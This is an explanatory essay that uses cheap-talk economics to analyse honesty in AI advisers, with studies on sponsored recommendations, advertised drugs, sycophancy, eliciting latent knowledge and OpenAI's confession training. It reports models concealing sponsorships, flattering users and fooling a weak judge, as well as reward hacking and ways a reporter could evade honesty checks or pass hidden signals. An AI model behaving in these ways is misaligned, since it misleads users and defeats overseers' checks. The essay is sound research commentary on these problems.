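The customer didn't need to know that a sponsor existed. A likely explanation is that models seldom misstate facts about flights, and recommending the expensive flight is hard to justify once both prices are in the reply. But the model may also have inferred from the request what kind of answer the customer wanted, and given that more weight than the operator's suggestion. If so, a firmer instruction from the operator might reverse the effect. The method also requires facts that can be listed in a table, such as the prices of two flights. Which of two laptops suits a customer better may not be such a fact.

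### Advertised drugs

A model can favor a product even if nobody asks it to. HealthDay's *Advertising Influences Large Language Models' Drug Choices* (2026) summarizes four experiments that Mahmud Omar and colleagues published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026. The researchers gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic descriptions of patients and asked them to recommend one of four drugs. In some prompts, a clearly labeled advertisement for one of the drugs came before the patient description. According to Inc. Russia, the advertisement described the drug but did not tell the model to recommend it.

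Across 258,559 responses and 33 medical scenarios, the models chose the advertised drug 47.6% of the time with the advertisement and 35.0% without it. In four combinations of model and scenario, the share rose from zero without the advertisement to 100% with it. Responses that chose the advertised drug repeated 53% of the advertisement's claims, but only 30% of those responses mentioned the advertisement.

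The advertisements shifted the models' recommendations among treatments that a doctor could defend, where medical knowledge gives the least guidance. There was no clear shift toward inferior drugs or toward supplements that lacked evidence. ConsumerAffairs' *Drug ads can influence AI treatment recommendations, study finds* adds that the researchers did not examine whether the changed answers affected prescriptions, spending or health. The shift also varied widely between developers. In an earlier version of the study, Inc. Russia reports, it was 29.8 percentage points for Google's models, 10.9 for OpenAI's and about 2 for Anthropic's.

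About a quarter of the recommendations for the advertised drug (12.6 of every 47.6) would not have occurred without the advertisement. A patient who receives one cannot tell whether the advertisement caused it, because the drug is a reasonable choice either way.

### Why figures look transparent and recommendations do not

The models in the number game revealed nearly everything, while those in the commercial tests often left the customer worse informed about what mattered. One reason is that the models in the number game reported a figure, and a listener can correct a constant exaggeration by subtracting it. A model that recommends one of two flights gives the same recommendation in very different situations, so the customer can't correct for its bias in the same way.

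The source of the bias also differs. The number game gives the model its own payoff with a bias of an exact size, and the models added exactly that amount. In the flight test the interest belongs to the company, and in the drug test it comes from a text that happens to precede the question. Neither of these interests has a numerical size that a model could add or a listener could subtract.

The interest can also belong to a third person. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) examines models that advise a chief executive whose bonus depends on the decision. In one trial, the bonus required an operating income of $9.8 million, and the forecast was $9.77 million. The model wrote in its reasoning that closing a research program would save $75,000 and lift the company above the target. It also wrote that the assessment had to be objective.

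In such trials, models could mention the bonus openly and treat it as a business reason for the decision, not as an interest to set aside. That is different from a model hiding a conflict it has recognized, and the paper makes no claim about what happens inside the model. A board member who reads about the bonus in the advice can at least discount the advice.

Most customers lack that knowledge, whereas the calibrated listener in the number game had seen the true states behind the model's messages. Suppose the sponsored flight is the better choice half the time, and the assistant recommends it whenever it is better and in half the cases where it is worse. Recommendations of the sponsored flight are then right two times in three, and recommendations of the other flight are always right. A customer who knows which airline pays can shop around only when the assistant recommends the sponsored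 flight. Other customers get advice that is right 75% of the time but can't tell which recommendations are less reliable.

The company's own data may not help either. *TourMart* (2026), which proposes a way to audit travel assistants, points out that platforms usually judge an assistant's messages by whether the traveler books. Steering someone to an unsuitable hotel with a high commission raises bookings just as a better match does.

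Wu et al. and Omar et al. could detect the influence because they varied the sponsor or the advertisement while keeping the customer's needs the same. An auditor can do this with any assistant whose prompts it can control, but a patient or traveler who sees only one answer cannot. The auditor needs about 240 answers with the advertisement and 240 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 35% to 47.6% at the usual 5% significance level.

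## Training AI systems to report truthfully

A company that wants honest advice from a language model can train the model as well as reword the prompt. Training changes how the model answers every later prompt. The cheap-talk results apply to a trained model only to the extent that it resembles the adviser in the theory.

### How a trained model differs from the adviser in the theory

Crawford and Sobel's adviser has fixed preferences over the decision-maker's action, but training need not give an AI model such preferences. Training rewards a model for its answers, usually before any user has acted on them, so the model may have no preference about which laptop a customer buys. In the flight-booking tests, the rate of sponsored recommendations changed a lot with the meaning of the instructions but less consistently with the size of the commission. A bias *b* can still summarize a model's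 behavior under one prompt, but the same value may be wrong under another.

The theory also assumes that the bias is the adviser's own. A chatbot can have several biases at once, because the shop that deploys it may ask it to make sales and the developer may have trained it on user ratings. Some biases are unintended. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, point out that a designer and an AI system share a goal in principle, because the designer sets it. A conflict arises when the reward the designer wrote differs from what the designer values. Their example is a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded a program for points. The program collected points by going round in circles and never finished the race.

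A trained model comes closer than a human adviser to having a fixed reporting rule. Its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay the same until the developer changes them, and an auditor can ask it the same question thousands of times. In the standard example, an adviser who could commit to a rule would choose one that reveals everything. But nobody can yet determine a model's whole rule from its weights, and a shop can quickly change the prompt. The developer or the shop also chooses the rule, and a seller that only wants sales would commit to a less informative one.

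The least realistic assumption is that users know the bias. The models in the flight tests usually left out the sponsorship, and even the developer may not know about a bias that came from training.

### Why approval is not the same as truth

Developers commonly train AI models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and developers then train the original model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The model is the adviser in this setting, and its payoff depends on what an evaluator thinks of its message. The truth affects that payoff only as far as the evaluator can recognize it.

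*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that labels computer code as correct or faulty. Suppose an engineer grades its answers on 1,000 pieces of code, 50 of which contain bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. A model that detects and reports every bug gets 950 answers marked right, while one that detects the same bugs but says what the engineer would say gets all 1,000 marked right. On the 50 subtle cases, the model therefore gets more reward by lying than by reporting honestly.

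The developer could leave the 50 difficult cases out of the training data, so that every grade is correct. Both rules would then score 950 out of 950, so training would not favor the honest one. The rules would behave differently only when users bring code with subtle bugs.

Friedl and colleagues prove a general version of both results. They call an answer truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it is the one the system considers most probable. If a system knows enough, its honest answers are also truthful, so correct grading rewards honesty. But if the evaluator makes mistakes in a pattern that a system can learn, every system that performs optimally in training copies the evaluator. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a system that copies it.

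The second theorem shows that feedback on behavior alone cannot guarantee an honest system, which is a weaker result than the paper's title suggests. It does not establish how often training produces a dishonest system. It also applies only to training methods that do not favor one equally capable system over another. A method that rewarded systems based on their internal workings might favor an honest system over an equally capable dishonest one.

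### A camera that someone has tampered with

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) pose the general problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show if people follow a given plan. Some plans would involve tampering with the cameras, so everything would look fine on screen while something terrible happened. The system's internal calculations may represent the tampering, but the people who judge the plan see only the predicted picture. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, describes the core difficulty as translating between the AI system's model of the world and a human's.

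Suppose the camera watches a diamond on a pedestal, and developers train a "reporter" to answer questions about the information the system holds. One reporter, the direct translator, reports whether the diamond is there. Another, the human simulator, gives the answer a person would give after seeing the picture. Their answers match as long as the picture is accurate. If a thief takes the diamond and feeds the camera a false image, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator reports that it is safe.

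The center then offered prizes for training methods that would produce the direct translator. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and gives counterexamples to the main types. Some entrants suggested rewarding a reporter whose answers differ between worlds that look the same on camera, since a human simulator's answers would be the same. But a human simulator can pass this test by choosing at random among the worlds that match the camera footage. Others suggested rewarding answers that help a second AI system with some task. But a reporter could pass information to that system through its choice of words while still giving false answers.

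These counterexamples describe how a method might fail in the worst case, but they don't show that ordinary training would produce such elaborate dishonesty. A human simulator is a serious worry mainly where it is easier to learn than a direct translator, for instance because the system's internal description of the world is very unlike a person's.

In the laptop shop example, a grader can check the specifications but not which model suits the customer. Training therefore rewards the AI for reporting specifications accurately and for making a recommendation that sounds right, whether or not it suits the customer.

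### Agreement with the user

An evaluator may know less than the model and may also have an opinion. Sycophancy means agreeing with a user at the expense of accuracy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tests for three forms of it by measuring how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, how often it shares whatever opinion the user has expressed, and how far it protects the user's self-image in social and moral dilemmas.

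A model that gives in to a user may have been unsure of its answer. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) therefore keeps only multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly both before and after the options are swapped. It then measures the share of these questions on which at least one wrong opinion stated by the user changes the model's answer. In cheap-talk terms, this method comes close to confirming that the adviser knows the state before testing what it reports. In all three language models tested, the share was higher when the user stated the opinion over several rounds than when the user stated it once.

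Sycophancy also affects personal advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, including when those actions involved deception or harm to others. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. According to the study's 2025 preprint, such a conversation also increased their trust in the model, which gives developers an incentive to keep the behavior.

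A sycophantic AI system biases its reports towards whatever the listener already believes. It is therefore closer to Ottaviani and Sørensen's forecaster, who shades reports towards the listener's expectations, than to the sender in Crawford and Sobel's model, whose bias always points in the same direction.

Advice from a model that tends to agree with users can still be informative. Suppose users' stated beliefs are right 70% of the time, and a model confirms every true belief and half of the false ones. A belief that the model confirms is then right 82% of the time, and one that it disputes is always wrong. For a user who knows about this bias, disagreement is strong evidence that the belief is wrong, while agreement is only weak evidence that it is right. If the model confirmed every belief, its agreement would give the user no information.

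### How training turns a mild preference into a strong habit

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on human preferences makes a model more sycophantic. In their idealized account, training multiplies the original probability of each answer *y* by

e^(β*r*(*y*)),

where *r* is the reward and β measures how hard the training pushes, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If agreeing answers earn more reward than correcting ones, agreement becomes more common.

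Training can turn a slight preference among raters into near-constant behavior in the model. Suppose a user has stated a false belief, the model initially agrees with it 20% of the time, and raters choose agreement over a correction 60% of the time. In the usual statistical model of such choices, the reward for agreement is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, so training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^β. The model then agrees 27% of the time at β = 1, 65% at β = 5, and 94% at β = 10.

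A model that rarely agreed with the false belief to begin with is much less vulnerable. If it agreed one time in a thousand before training, it would still agree less than 1% of the time at β = 5.

Raters can also prefer agreement in most comparisons without making the model more sycophantic. Suppose that for nine corrections in ten, they choose agreement the same 60% of the time, but the tenth is so clear that they choose the correction 99% of the time. They still choose agreement in 54% of comparisons overall. But the reward depends on the strength of each preference as well as its direction, so corrections earn more reward on average and training makes agreement less common.

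Shapira and colleagues then tested publicly available reward models on factual questions that each included a user's mistaken belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The answers that agreed received a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When they generated several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose with the number of answers on these questions and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

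They propose subtracting a fixed amount from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the example, a deduction of 0.41 cancels the raters' preference, and the model's rate of agreement stays at 20%. They prove that the smallest sufficient deduction changes the trained model less than any other way of preventing the increase in agreement, but they did not train a model with it. Like any penalty, the deduction works only if someone establishes during training that the user's belief is false and that the answer endorses it. An evaluator who shares the user's mistake will not apply it.

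They also conjecture that a model becomes more sycophantic if the people who wrote the prompts also rate the answers, because raters tend to favor answers that match their own beliefs. A developer could test this by giving the answers to independent raters.

### A second report that only honesty can improve

Training a model to report truthfully is difficult partly because a single reward covers accuracy, helpfulness, style and much else, so the model can gain on one count by cheating on another. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to reward honesty separately. After answering, the model is told to write a "confession". In it, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions that the answer should have followed, reports whether it followed each one, and notes anything doubtful.

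A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. This score does not affect the reward for the main answer, so the model is not penalized for admitting a violation. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, four of the OpenAI researchers compare this to an anonymous tip line where wrongdoers can turn themselves in, collect a reward, and keep the proceeds of what they did.

In cheap-talk terms, the design removes the bias from the second message, the confession. An assistant that exaggerates when recommending a laptop gets its reward from the recommendation, and nothing it writes in the confession can change that reward. It therefore has no reason to distort the confession, and the honesty score gives it a reason to be accurate.

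OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks meant to provoke misbehavior. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whether or not the count was right. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

Averaged over the tests, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those where the model did as it was told, so the share of violations it failed to confess is higher. That share would be about 9% if the model broke an instruction in half of the cases, and 44% if it did so in a tenth of them.

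In another experiment, a weak judge scored both the model's main answers and its confessions. The model learned to fool the judge in its main answers, and their true accuracy fell while their apparent accuracy rose. But its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that it is easier to give a true account with evidence than to invent one that will satisfy the judge.

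This explanation probably holds best for the model's own conduct, because the conversation contains the evidence, such as the number of words in a sentence. The conversation doesn't show whether the laptop at 0.40 would have suited the customer better than the one at 0.50, so a false account of that may be just as easy to write as a true one. A confession could still help the customer, since it has to list the instructions that the answer was supposed to follow, and an honest one would include the shop's request to favor a sponsor. But the customer would have to see the confession, and the shop may control that.

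OpenAI reports that nearly all the missed violations came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes the model had not noticed. A model can't confess a mistake it hasn't detected, and telling an unnoticed mistake from a concealed one requires judgment. OpenAI also describes the work as a small proof of concept and says that confessions reveal bad behavior but don't prevent it.

Keeping the reward for confessions separate from the reward for recommendations may be harder once people act on the confessions. If a shop withdraws every recommendation that its assistant admits exaggerating, and later trains the assistant on sales, each admission lowers the assistant's reward. This gives its confessions the same bias as its recommendations.

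### Truthfulness as a legal and social standard

*Truthful AI* (2021) proposes to hold AI systems to an explicit standard of truthfulness. Social norms already govern what people say, as do laws against fraud, perjury and defamation, but these are awkward to apply to software because they often depend on what the speaker believed or intended. The proposed standard covers "negligent falsehoods", false statements that the system should have been able to avoid. Some institutions would certify systems before release, and others would judge disputed statements afterwards.

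Training AI systems to report truthfully changes the penalty in the cheap-talk model but not the bias. It has practical advantages over policing human advisers. One model makes similar statements to millions of people, so a single test can cover many conversations, and the company behind the model can afford a fine.

Judges can apply the standard only to claims they know enough to assess. The standard also doesn't cover omissions, such as an undisclosed sponsorship, or vague praise, such as "a great choice". The proposal gives someone the authority to decide what counts as false, and *Truthful AI* itself warns that political interests could capture that authority and use it for censorship.

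### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubt that any set of rewards and penalties can cover everything that matters. Economists reached this conclusion long ago about contracts between people, because the parties can't foresee every situation and courts can't verify everything the parties can observe. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that rewards for AI systems have gaps for the same reasons, and that designers should expect the gaps rather than treat them as mistakes.

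Strongly rewarding what a designer can measure may worsen what the designer can't measure well. For example, when a garage pays its mechanics for each completed repair, they tell customers that they need repairs they don't need, because repairs are easier to count than honest diagnoses. The garage may do better with a fixed wage. A developer that can measure an AI system's sales precisely but its honesty only roughly faces the same choice. Reducing the reward for sales may produce better advice than increasing the penalty for the lies the developer happens to catch.

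Another response from contract theory is to "sell the firm" to the agent, so that the agent bears all the consequences of its decisions. For an AI system, this would mean a reward that reflects the company's overall results, including complaints, returns and lost customers. This reduces the bias, because an assistant that loses reward when a customer returns a laptop has less to gain from exaggeration. But it aligns the assistant with the shop, so if the shop profits from selling laptops that are somewhat too expensive, *b* falls only to the level of the shop's own bias.

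Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the surrounding norms and institutions fill the gaps in human contracts. A worker hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way, even if the contract doesn't mention vases, because the worker knows what an employer, a court or a colleague would say about breaking it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will need a similar ability to consult the norms of the people they work for. For an adviser, the relevant norm might be that a customer who asks for a recommendation expects to hear about any commission.

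### Honesty as a trained trait

Developers also publish documents that describe how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, and train the models to follow them. If such a document includes a general requirement of honesty, the training is meant to raise the lying cost *k* in Kartik's formula, so that the model would avoid false statements even if the shop profited from them and nobody would check.

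If this approach succeeded, it would cover cases that no regulator or contract had foreseen, and it would protect credulous customers. But an evaluator has to judge during training which answers were honest, so the model may again learn to avoid only the statements that an evaluator would call false.

The trait must also be broad enough to cover omissions. The models in the flight tests often left out the sponsorship but apparently misstated no prices or flight times, so they behaved like an adviser who is penalized for false statements but not for omissions. To discourage such omissions, training would have to reward the accuracy of the customer's resulting beliefs, which an evaluator can't observe by reading only the assistant's answer. A developer could instead ask customers afterwards what they had understood and score their replies against the facts that someone can check.
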